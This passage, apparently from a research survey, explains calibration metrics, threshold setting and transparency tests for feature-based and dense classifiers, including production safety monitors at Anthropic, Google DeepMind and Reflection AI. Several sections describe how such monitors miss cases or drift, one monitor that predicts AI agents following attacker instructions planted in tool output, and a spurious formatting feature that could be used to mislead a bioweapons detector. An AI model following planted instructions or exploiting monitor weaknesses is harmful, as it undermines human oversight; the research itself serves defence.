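A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the score. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) credits the diagram to Murphy and Winkler (1977). The points of a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Here all four points lie below the diagonal, so the classifier overstates the chance of a complaint.

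The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) | average score in bin b − share of positives in bin b |

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a predictor can reach zero ECE by returning the average outcome for every input. If 30 of 100 messages were positive, a classifier that scored every message 0.3 would have an ECE of zero but could not tell any two messages apart.

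The Brier score does not reward this. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The classifier in the table has a Brier score of 0.162, while always answering 0.3 gives 0.21. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the improvement over that baseline as a skill score, which here is (0.21 − 0.162) / 0.21 = 0.23. If the company replaced the four scores with the observed shares, the Brier score would fall by 0.019 to 0.143. That reduction is the part of the score due to miscalibration. The remaining 0.143 is due to the classifier not fully separating complaints from other messages.

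The AUC would stay at 0.83, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Any other change that preserves the order, such as squaring every probability, would also leave it the same. The AUC comparisons in earlier sections therefore don't measure calibration.

ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. In a wide bin, scores that are too high can cancel scores that are too low. A narrow bin holds few examples, so chance differences look like miscalibration. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) avoids choosing bins by using a measure based on cumulative deviations.

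### What miscalibrates each kind

Regularisation can pull the probabilities from either kind of classifier too close to the base rate, which here is the share of complaints in the training data. An extremely strong penalty sets every weight to zero, leaving only the intercept, so every message gets the base rate. A less extreme penalty moves the scores part of the way there. For example, the complaint classifier has weights of 2.0 for a refund, 1.5 for an angry tone and −2.5 for thanks, and an intercept of −1.0. If a penalty halved the weights and left the intercept alone, an angry message about a refund would score 0.68 instead of 0.92. A builder who selects features with L1 and doesn't refit afterwards is likely to have this problem.

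A dense head more often errs in the other direction, toward overconfidence. When it has more weights than examples, it can usually separate its training data perfectly. Multiplying all the weights by a number above one then makes the training predictions more confident and always reduces the training error, so only the penalty stops the weights from growing. A new message with log-odds of 2 has a probability of 0.88. If the weights and intercept were five times as large, its probability would exceed 0.9999, whether or not it is a complaint. The AUC would stay the same, so a builder who chooses λ by AUC may choose too weak a penalty. Log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the true class), is a better guide because confident mistakes increase it sharply.

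A classifier on three binary features can give at most 2³ = 8 distinct scores, one for each group of messages with the same features. Those scores can still be perfectly calibrated. If half the messages in a group are complaints, 0.5 is a calibrated score for all of them, even though a better classifier might tell the two halves apart. But the formula may not give every group the right score, because it has only four numbers (three weights and an intercept) to fit eight groups. If thanking the staff makes a complaint much less likely in messages about refunds but not in angry messages, a single weight for thanks will be wrong for both. The company can detect this by counting the complaints in each group. Counting works less well with 16 features, because most of the 65,536 possible groups would be empty.

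Errors in the features cause miscalibration too. The final layer of a concept bottleneck receives only the predicted concepts, so it cannot correct a wrong one. Suppose 80% of messages that mention a refund are complaints, and 20% of the rest are. A formula fitted to human labels of this one feature gives a complaint probability of 0.80 when the feature is present. If the detector is right about 90% of the messages it marks, the true share of complaints among them is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, assuming the wrongly marked messages are complaints as often as other messages that don't mention a refund.

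The sequential models of Koh and colleagues fit the final layer to predicted concepts rather than true ones, so they can learn the figure of 0.74. But if new phrasing later reduces the detector's precision to 60%, the true share falls to 0.56 while the formula still gives 0.74.

### When the base rate changes

Classifiers are often trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although positives are rare in use. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.90 to 9% of complaints and 1% of other messages. In a balanced dataset, nine out of ten messages with this score are complaints, so the score is calibrated. Now suppose that only 1% of 10,000 incoming messages are complaints. Nine of the 100 complaints get this score, but so do 99 of the 9,900 other messages. The probability that a message with this score is a complaint is now 9/108, or 0.083.

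If π₀ is the base rate in training and π₁ the base rate in use, the general correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

In the example, the corrected odds are 9 × (0.01/0.99) / 1 = 1/11, which is again a probability of 0.083. In log-odds, the correction subtracts 4.6 from every score, so the builder only has to change the intercept. If the complaint classifier above had been trained on balanced data, its intercept would go from −1.0 to −5.6. The correction is just as simple for a dense head, and it doesn't change the ranking or the AUC.

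This correction is valid only if complaints and other messages each look as they did in training and only their proportions have changed. Training on every available negative example helps when positives are scarce, but it can make positives rarer in training than in use, in which case the classifier may need the opposite correction.

### Repairing the probabilities

Three common methods adjust the scores of a finished classifier using labelled examples that it was not trained on. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds s by one number T:

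p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

With T = 2, log-odds of 4 become 2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. This reduces a head's overconfidence, but it cannot move a probability across 0.5, so it does not help when all the scores are too high. Platt scaling replaces the log-odds s with As + B, where A stretches or shrinks them and B shifts them, so it can also correct for a changed base rate.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose five messages, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It can correct distortions of almost any shape, provided the scores rank the messages correctly. But it can overfit small samples, as it does here by assigning a probability of 1 on the evidence of only two messages.

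Calibration methods that fit only one or two numbers need perhaps a hundred or a few hundred labeled examples, while a common rule of thumb for isotonic regression is about a thousand. Both need more when positives are rare, because if 1% of messages are complaints, a random sample of a thousand contains only about ten.

Temperature and Platt scaling do not make a feature classifier harder to read, because the result is still a weighted sum. With A = 0.8 and B = −0.3, the weights of the complaint classifier become 1.6, 1.2 and −2.0, and the intercept becomes −1.1. Isotonic regression adds a table that converts the total score into a probability. For three binary features the table has at most eight rows, and people who use scoring sheets are familiar with such tables. Editing the formula is more of a problem, because if the company deletes a feature that it considers unfair, the remaining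 scores may no longer be calibrated, and it has to repeat the calibration.

### What the studies measured

The clearest evidence of poor calibration in dense heads comes from medicine. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear heads on four language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They tested each head on four writing styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. The average AUC was 0.775 on textbook prose, but the average ECE over all 16 combinations of model and style was 0.341. For one model, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Each head had roughly three to five times as many weights as its 800 training examples, so perfectly separable training data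 is a likely cause of the poor calibration.

Platt scaling reduced the average ECE to 0.135, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression overfitted, which is plausible because each fit used only about 100 examples. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations had an ECE above 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration. However, this limit is hard to meet in such a small test, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance if 100 test examples were spread evenly over ten bins.

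Other dense heads are well calibrated without correction. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.000 to 0.010 for two linear heads on academic papers, Reddit posts, reviews and news, compared with 0.002 to 0.033 for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa. The task may explain much of the contrast with the medical heads, because a head that is almost always right can give probabilities close to 0 and 1 and still be well calibrated.

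Dense activations can also help to calibrate the language model itself. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how far a model's probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question was from the ideal, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Adding the predicted differences to the model's probabilities cut ECE by about half on average across three models. The improvement was nearly as large on four benchmarks they had not trained on. Switching off single SAE latents had a negligible effect, and the researchers conclude that information about correctness is spread over many neurons. This would fit the weak results of pooled latents at judging answers, but they did not test it by training a classifier on a few latents.

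These ECE values are not comparable across studies because the studies calculate ECE differently. Mishra and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Miao and colleagues used 25 and counted only the probability of the model's top answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used bins with the same number of predictions in each.

For concept bottleneck models, *Concepts Worth Having* measures the calibration of the concept scores, not of the final labels. It compares models that get their concept labels from vision-language models, including the label-free method and VLG-CBM, with a version that adds a few human labels. The version with human labels had the best-calibrated concepts on every dataset but one, where it came second. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also evaluates each concept separately, using the Brier score and ECE.

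Calibration of individual concepts matters because people can use a concept's uncertainty to decide which scores to check and correct. In a small sample of images, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a model designed to express uncertainty often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to see. Even when the concepts are well calibrated, the final probabilities may not be, because the final layer can combine the concepts badly.

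None of these studies compares the final probabilities of a feature classifier and a dense head on the same data, and none tests a scoring sheet, so they cannot establish which kind is better calibrated.

### Thresholds with a fixed false-positive rate

A company that only needs to decide which messages to flag can do so without probabilities. It can score 1,000 harmless messages and set the threshold so that ten of them exceed it, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of harmful messages, and it works even if the scores are badly calibrated.

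The share of flags that are correct still depends on the base rate. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of all messages are harmful, about 48% of the flags are correct. If only 0.1% are harmful, that share falls to about 8%.

A feature classifier with few distinct scores may not be able to meet the target false-positive rate. If the highest-scoring group contains 4% of all harmless messages, the company can choose a rate of 0% or 4%, but not 1%. A dense head gives almost every message a different score, so the company can set its threshold much more finely.

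Gao (2026) calculates how many harmless examples are needed to set a reliable threshold in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless examples, the chance that more than a share α of future ones will exceed it is at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% will exceed it, m must be at least 59. A 1% limit requires 299 examples, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The guarantee also requires that future inputs come from the same distribution.

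Gao's tests show that a monitor can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at a chosen threshold. One dense monitor predicted when an AI agent would follow instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. It ranked single attempts with an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors with a target false-alarm rate of 10% had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

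Repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate further. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If any single alarm would interrupt the conversation, the company should set the false-alarm limit for the whole conversation.

### The production monitors of 2026

AI companies now use dense heads to screen conversations with their models, and they choose thresholds in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The paper compares classifiers at thresholds that each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the final system, a linear head scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model. The system then adds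 the two classifiers' log-odds, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The head passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of that, so the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The head can therefore have a false-positive rate that would be far too high if each of its flags led to a refusal.

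In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, instead of fixing one rate. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed cyberattack requests and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. With calibrated probabilities, they could have derived a threshold directly from how bad each error is. For example, if missing an attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag every request whose probability of being an attack is above 0.1. Searching for the threshold on validation data works without calibration, but the result depends on the mix of examples in that data.

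Kramár and colleagues also tested two thresholds on the head's score, with a language model deciding the cases that fell between them. Sending 8% of the cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the head or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the monitors that Google deployed in Gemini.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) propose a dense monitor with about 350,000 parameters for Reflection AI's model Beam in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They set thresholds so that it would flag at most 1% or 5% of the harmless agent sessions in their validation data. At the 5% setting, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. With the same thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of harmless requests about cybersecurity.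 A classifier's false-positive rate therefore depends on the kind of traffic it monitors, so a company needs to measure the rate on its own traffic.

The false-positive rate can also change when the traffic stays the same but the company updates the language model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept linear heads and their thresholds fixed while they replaced the underlying model with a newer version. In 18 such comparisons, starting from a false-positive rate of about 1%, the rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a company that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

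Shire and Kim brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold, which required no new labels. They tested only dense heads. An SAE classifier would probably need the same check, and its builder would also have to test whether the old dictionary and its descriptions still fit the new model's activations.

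## How is transparency measured?

Researchers measure four things they call transparency: how short an explanation is, whether each feature matches its name, whether changing a feature has the stated effect, and whether people can use the explanation to predict or judge the classifier's output. A classifier can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the formulas described earlier are short, but their features are misnamed.

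Length is the easiest to measure. The numbers of effective and contributing concepts, both described earlier, measure it, but neither shows how many concepts a person can use. There is little evidence on this. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people preferred a handful of concepts per explanation. But people who prefer five concepts might still judge a classifier better with fifteen. Popular limits such as five concepts or 16 latents are therefore conventions, not measured limits of understanding.

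### Checking concepts against human labels

Names are easiest to check when people have labelled the concepts in every image. Panousis and Marcos used two such datasets, the bird photographs with 312 attributes and a collection of scenes with 102. They compared two sources of concept scores: a predictor trained on the human labels, and CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name, which requires no labels. Each model then learns which concepts to switch on for a given image, and a linear layer predicts the class from those. For an image with M possible concepts,

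sparsity = 1 − (active concepts / M)

precision = active concepts that are really present / active concepts

Panousis and Marcos average both over all images, counting precision as zero when no concept is active. They combine them with the classifier's accuracy in a harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest component, so a model with almost no correct concepts gets a low score however accurate it is.

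The table shows the results on birds with the larger of two CLIP networks. The models select concepts with an L1 penalty, with an L0 penalty (which depends on the number of active concepts), or by learning a probability that each concept is active. Each row shows the version of that model with the highest Clarity.

| Concept scores | Selection | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Precision | Binary accuracy (%) | Clarity |
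|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 68.8 | 0.974 | 0.175 | 88.2 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2 | 0.837 | 0.153 | 78.5 | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Probability | 76.4 | 0.956 | 0.182 | 87.1 | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | L1 | 77.3 | 0.941 | 0.474 | 89.6 | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor | L0 | 80.0 | 0.843 | 0.339 | 84.8 | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Probability | 77.5 | 0.966 | 0.538 | 90.2 | 0.72 |

The most accurate model, at 83.2%, activates about 51 concepts per photograph, of which about eight are correct. The clearest model is 77.5% accurate and activates about 11, of which about six are correct. On a photograph of a cactus wren, the first model activated 27 concepts, two of them correct, while the second activated 12, six of them correct.

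A typical photograph shows about 30 of the 312 attributes, so concepts picked at random would have a precision of about 0.10. The most accurate model's precision was 0.15, which is not much better. CLIP could barely detect these attributes (AUC 0.565), yet classifiers built on its scores identified species about as well as those built on the trained predictor. Panousis and Marcos call this "flexibility", a model's capacity to improve its predictions by departing from what its concepts mean, and regard it as a form of leakage.

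The same trade-off appears within a plain bottleneck model when we change the threshold for counting a concept as active. Raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5 increased precision from 0.13 to 0.65 and lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 61.7%.

Many papers report binary accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no concept labels that a model gets right, instead of precision. Binary accuracy hides most of these differences because most concepts are absent from any one photograph. The first and last rows of the table are only two points apart (88.2% and 90.2%), although precision is three times as high in the last row. A model that marked every concept absent would get roughly 282 of the 312 labels right and score about 90%, the same as the clearest model.

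Precision ignores omissions, so the clearest model is not penalized for leaving out 28 of the cactus wren's 34 attributes. Panousis and Marcos intend this, since a short explanation can be informative without being complete. Precision is also affected by two problems described earlier. The bird labels are noisy, and a model can infer a correct concept from the species instead of detecting it.

### What the Clarity score depends on

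Sparsity is the share of the vocabulary that is inactive, so it depends on how many concepts the builder lists. If 51 of 312 concepts are active, sparsity is 0.84. If the list had 10,000 concepts, the same 51 would give 0.995, but the reader would still have 51 concepts to read. Clarity scores are therefore comparable only between models with the same list.

Panousis and Marcos compared other methods by replacing those methods' concept lists with the 312 bird attributes. The label-free method then had a precision of 0.17 and the post-hoc method 0.11. Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that this is a little unfair to both methods, which were designed for much larger vocabularies.

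Using the harmonic mean is also a choice. For the most accurate model, ten more points of precision would raise Clarity by about 0.14, while ten more points of accuracy would raise it by less than 0.01. Panousis and Marcos defend this by arguing that accuracy cannot make up for false concepts. That is reasonable if people use the model for its explanations. A user who mainly needs correct answers and only occasionally reads explanations would want different weights, and would learn more from the three separate numbers than from their mean.

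### The study of 50 people

Panousis and Marcos then tested whether Clarity agrees with human judgement. They recruited 50 people online, without requiring any knowledge of birds, and gave each of them 30 examples, each listing a model's active concepts for a bird photograph. Each concept came with its contribution to the prediction, in green if it supported the predicted species and in red if it opposed it. Participants rated whether the model was right on a five-point scale from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost sure it was right). A model's average rating is its "trust" score.

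Across eight models, Clarity correlated with trust at 0.97, compared with 0.94 for precision alone and 0.63 for sparsity. Accuracy correlated negatively with trust (−0.47), although with so few models this could easily be chance.

Eight models are too few to show that Clarity is better than competing measures. The models also fall into two groups, those with a trained predictor, whose trust averaged 0.79, and those that relied on CLIP, whose trust averaged −0.03. Any measure that separates these groups will correlate strongly with trust. The geometric mean of the same three components also had a correlation of 0.97 with trust, as did a version of Clarity without sparsity.

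A more basic limit is that trust ratings don't measure understanding. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 photographs. A participant who is almost sure that it is right every time gives it the highest possible trust score without catching any of its 20 mistakes. A test of understanding would compare the ratings of right and wrong predictions, for example with an AUC, but the published correlations use only the average rating. Participants can also trust a model too little, as they did with the CLIP models, which usually identified the bird correctly. They were probably reacting to concepts that did not fit the photograph, which would also explain why precision alone predicts trust so well.

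### Testing descriptions on unseen text

SAE latents and neurons come without human labels, so researchers test how well a proposed description predicts what activates them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of a language model designed to have few active neurons, uses a typical version of this test. GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the passages that activate it most. Using only that description, it then tries to distinguish ten new passages that activate the neuron from ten that do not. Average accuracy over 100 neurons was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction error, where chance is 0.5.

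The choice of passages largely determines what such a score means. Suppose a latent fires only on refunds, but its description is "mentions money". A judge who relies on the description is tested on 50 passages that activate the latent, all of which mention money, and 50 that don't activate it. If the second 50 are random, perhaps one mentions money, so the judge gets 99 out of 100 right. If they are near misses about prices and wages, the judge expects the latent to fire on all of them and gets only 50 right.

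*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls this kind of description too generic, as when a neuron for dogs is labeled "animals". A description can also be too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. Varied positives reveal that error, but near misses do not. Tests that include the most strongly activating passages can miss it, because those passages resemble the ones the description came from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen passages alone than on a mixture that included the top-activating ones.

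Delisle and Tan guard against both errors. Their test uses up to 50 activating passages from the full range of activation strengths and 50 random passages on which the latent is inactive. It also includes up to 50 harder negatives, on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. The test passages come from different articles than the descriptions do, and two language models judge each other's descriptions.

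A true label may still fail to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features from two language models. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". A classifier that gave one "plural nouns" feature a weight of 2 and another a weight of −2 would be unreadable, even though both labels were true. Many of the repeated labels belong to features in different layers, so a classifier built on a single layer would have fewer duplicates.

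McCann proposes testing a description against the feature's closest neighbours. A judge sees two passages, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the one that fits the description better. The description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature. McCann has not yet run the procedure, which takes roughly 32 times as many judgements as an ordinary test, but a builder could still use it for a formula with 16 features.

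### Does the feature fire whenever it should?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test latents without using descriptions. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and have the model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. Unlike the usual test, this method can distinguish a faulty latent from a faulty description.

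Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were suitable, people compared them with the originals without knowing which kind they were seeing. They rated 79% of the passages that did not activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did.

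About 6% of well-described latents therefore miss at least half of the cases they seem to cover. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in the largest dictionary. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Feature absorption, described earlier, is one known cause of low sensitivity. Latents selected for a feature classifier should each be tested on new positives, because a high description score does not rule out frequent misses.

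### Shortcuts, random dictionaries and untrained networks

A judge can sometimes pass a description test without reading the description. In a common variant called fuzzing, the test marks certain tokens in each passage and the judge decides whether they fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests of GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating passages had 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marks on the non-activating passages, and only counted marks, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

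A high score alone is weak evidence about a description if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. Chen did not find that the language models used this shortcut, or that published rankings of features are wrong. A simple control is to give the judge another feature's description. On passages cut at random positions, one judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right description, and 0.01 when it had a shuffled one.

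Other controls replace part of the system with something random. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. These scored 0.87 on description tests, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries, so a high average score does not prove that a dictionary has found the network's own concepts. However, the directions were not fully random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to change in training. Dictionaries with completely fixed parts mostly did worse. When the encoder was random and fixed, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

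Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, and descriptions of the latents often scored about as well as descriptions of latents from the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to about chance.

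A likely explanation is that a random network still passes on which word it received, so a latent can respond reliably to the word "refund" although the network has learned nothing about refunds. Latents from random networks were more closely tied to single tokens than those from trained networks, and only the trained networks' latents became more abstract in later layers. A latent tied to a single token may still have an accurate description and be useful in a classifier. The result is therefore a problem for anyone who takes a high score as evidence of what the network has learned, but less of a problem for a builder who only needs a reliable detector with a correct name.

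Some researchers score an image latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The score depends heavily on the network used to compare the images. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that CLIP consistently gave higher scores than two other networks, because its vectors for any two images tend to be similar. They note that the field has no agreed measure of whether a latent stands for a single concept.

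### Does changing a feature have the stated effect?

A feature classifier's weights determine how changing a feature's value affects the prediction. We still need to test whether changing the property it represents in the input changes the feature, and therefore the prediction.

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes such a test for a sentiment classifier that gives non-zero weights to only a few of a network's unnamed features. For each feature, the researchers listed words that raise its activation and words that lower it. They then replaced a word from the first list in a sentence with one from the second. This flipped the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time. The company could run a similar test by deleting the refund request from a message and checking that the refund feature switches off.

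A stronger claim is that the language model itself uses the feature. To test this, researchers edit the latents and observe how the model's output changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the part of the activation that the autoencoder cannot rebuild, so that the edit is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ contains the edited latents. Replacing h with the autoencoder's reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

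Passing such a test is not conclusive either. In one benchmark, researchers replace latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The nearly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.73 on this benchmark, and the normal ones scored 0.72. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

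This kind of evidence is essential for a monitor that is supposed to reveal why an AI agent acted as it did, but a company that sorts complaints does not need it, because the company makes no claim about how the language model works.

### A scale of evidence

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues set out what counts as weak, moderate and stronger evidence for four claims about SAE features.

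| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is right | A label that rests on selected activating examples | Correct predictions on unseen positives and negatives | Success on near misses and counterexamples, and against similar features |
| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good results on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision for rival methods, and checks for confounding and data leakage |
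| The feature plays a part in the model's computation | Features that are active together, or changes in behaviour without proper controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Changes of meaning in the input, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative pathways |
| The feature can control behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Equally well-selected rivals, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

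The scale applies to single claims, so one study can offer strong evidence for prediction and weak evidence for a description. Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy for neuron descriptions, which is moderate evidence because the negative examples were random passages. The scale does not cover whether people understand the resulting classifier.

### What could count as transparency for a dense head?

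A dense head has no named inputs, but its output is a single number that the company can study as it would a latent. It can read the messages with the highest scores, describe what they have in common, and test that description on new messages, including near misses. It should also read messages from the rest of the score range, because most errors occur near the threshold. This shows what the head responds to, but not which parts of a message raised the score.

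An SAE can provide a breakdown afterwards. If the head computes s = b + uᵀh, and the activation is h = Dz + a + e, where e is the reconstruction error, then

s = (b + uᵀa) + Σᵢ zᵢ(uᵀdᵢ) + uᵀe

where dᵢ is column i of D. Each latent's contribution is its activation times the match between its direction and the head's weights. The last term is the part of the score that no latent accounts for. If the latents contribute 1.1 to a message's score and the error term 1.3, the named part explains less than half of the total. The breakdown is exact, but the sum may have many terms, and each latent's description needs the same tests as before.

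The company could also fit a small feature classifier to imitate the head and inspect that instead. If the two agree on 95% of messages, the imitation differs from the head on 50 in every 1,000. Even where they agree, their reasons can differ. A head that relies on the reference number from a web form and an imitation that relies on "mentions a refund" will agree as long as those two features occur together.

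Human tests offer the fairest comparison because they work for both kinds of classifier. One group could study the interpretable classifier's formula while another studied sample messages with the dense head's scores, and each group could then predict its classifier's decisions on new messages. The 2021 study of sparse layers came closest. Its annotators looked at features behind a model's mistakes and tried to identify the pattern in the data that caused those mistakes. They succeeded in 20% more cases when the final layer was sparse than when it was dense. Neither layer had named inputs, so the gain came from using fewer features rather than from naming them.

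## What does inspection reveal that a dense head would hide?

Researchers have found faults in classifiers by inspecting their named features. Most of these faults came from the training data, so a dense head trained on the same data had them too. In the two cases where researchers checked, examining what the dense head responded to exposed the same fault. Names matter more when someone wants to correct or contest a single decision, although an accurate correction can make the prediction worse.

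### A formatting rule in synthetic data

Bricken and colleagues read the prompts that activated the most important features in their detector for prompts about biological weapons. One feature fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headings. It had a large negative weight, so it pushed the classification towards "harmless", although formatting has no obvious bearing on whether a prompt is dangerous.

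Bricken and colleagues then found that the feature was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and that a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a pattern in its training prompts that would not hold for real ones. The dense head had learned it too, and they showed that someone who knew about the flaw could mislead both classifiers.

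The problem would not have been clear from test scores alone. When the team removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on all but two of the synthetic test sets and did not change on the human-written prompts, so a builder who relied on the synthetic scores would have put the feature back.

Bricken and colleagues also tried to inspect the dense head by reading the prompts that most activated the vector entries with the largest weights. Many of these prompts contained polite thanks, which turned out to have much less influence on either classifier. This result favours named features. However, single entries rarely mean anything, so sorting texts by the head's total score is a fairer test.

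### Wrong labels and full stops

Kantamneni and colleagues made that comparison on two datasets. The first, CoLA, contains English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent had an AUC of 0.76 on this task and seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. It also fired on sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these looked wrong, such as "He will can go". The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted the label for 25% of them. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement when they checked their labels with native speakers.

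The 25% is probably too high. One sentence the panel rejected was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is literary but correct English.

The team also trained three classifiers on the original labels, one using the single latent, one using 128 latents and one using the dense vector. All three were about equally accurate overall when scored against the panel's verdicts. On the sentences that the panel considered mislabelled, the single latent did best and the dense head did considerably worse than either SAE classifier.

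That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence only when its prediction differs from the label. A coin toss would differ half the time, and a classifier that had learned the labels perfectly never would. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the single latent must also have made more mistakes than the dense head on the correctly labelled sentences. Its advantage is that one weight and an intercept cannot fit many labelling errors, so the sentences where its predictions differ from the labels are good ones to recheck. But the dense head also produced a good list. The sentences it most confidently classified as ungrammatical, despite their labels, included "Susan hopes herself to sleep", and the team drew the same conclusion from them.

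The second dataset contains texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked at how the texts ended. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The classifiers used only the last token, so they could use this difference. The team then ran the dense head over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and its highest scores were also mostly on punctuation.

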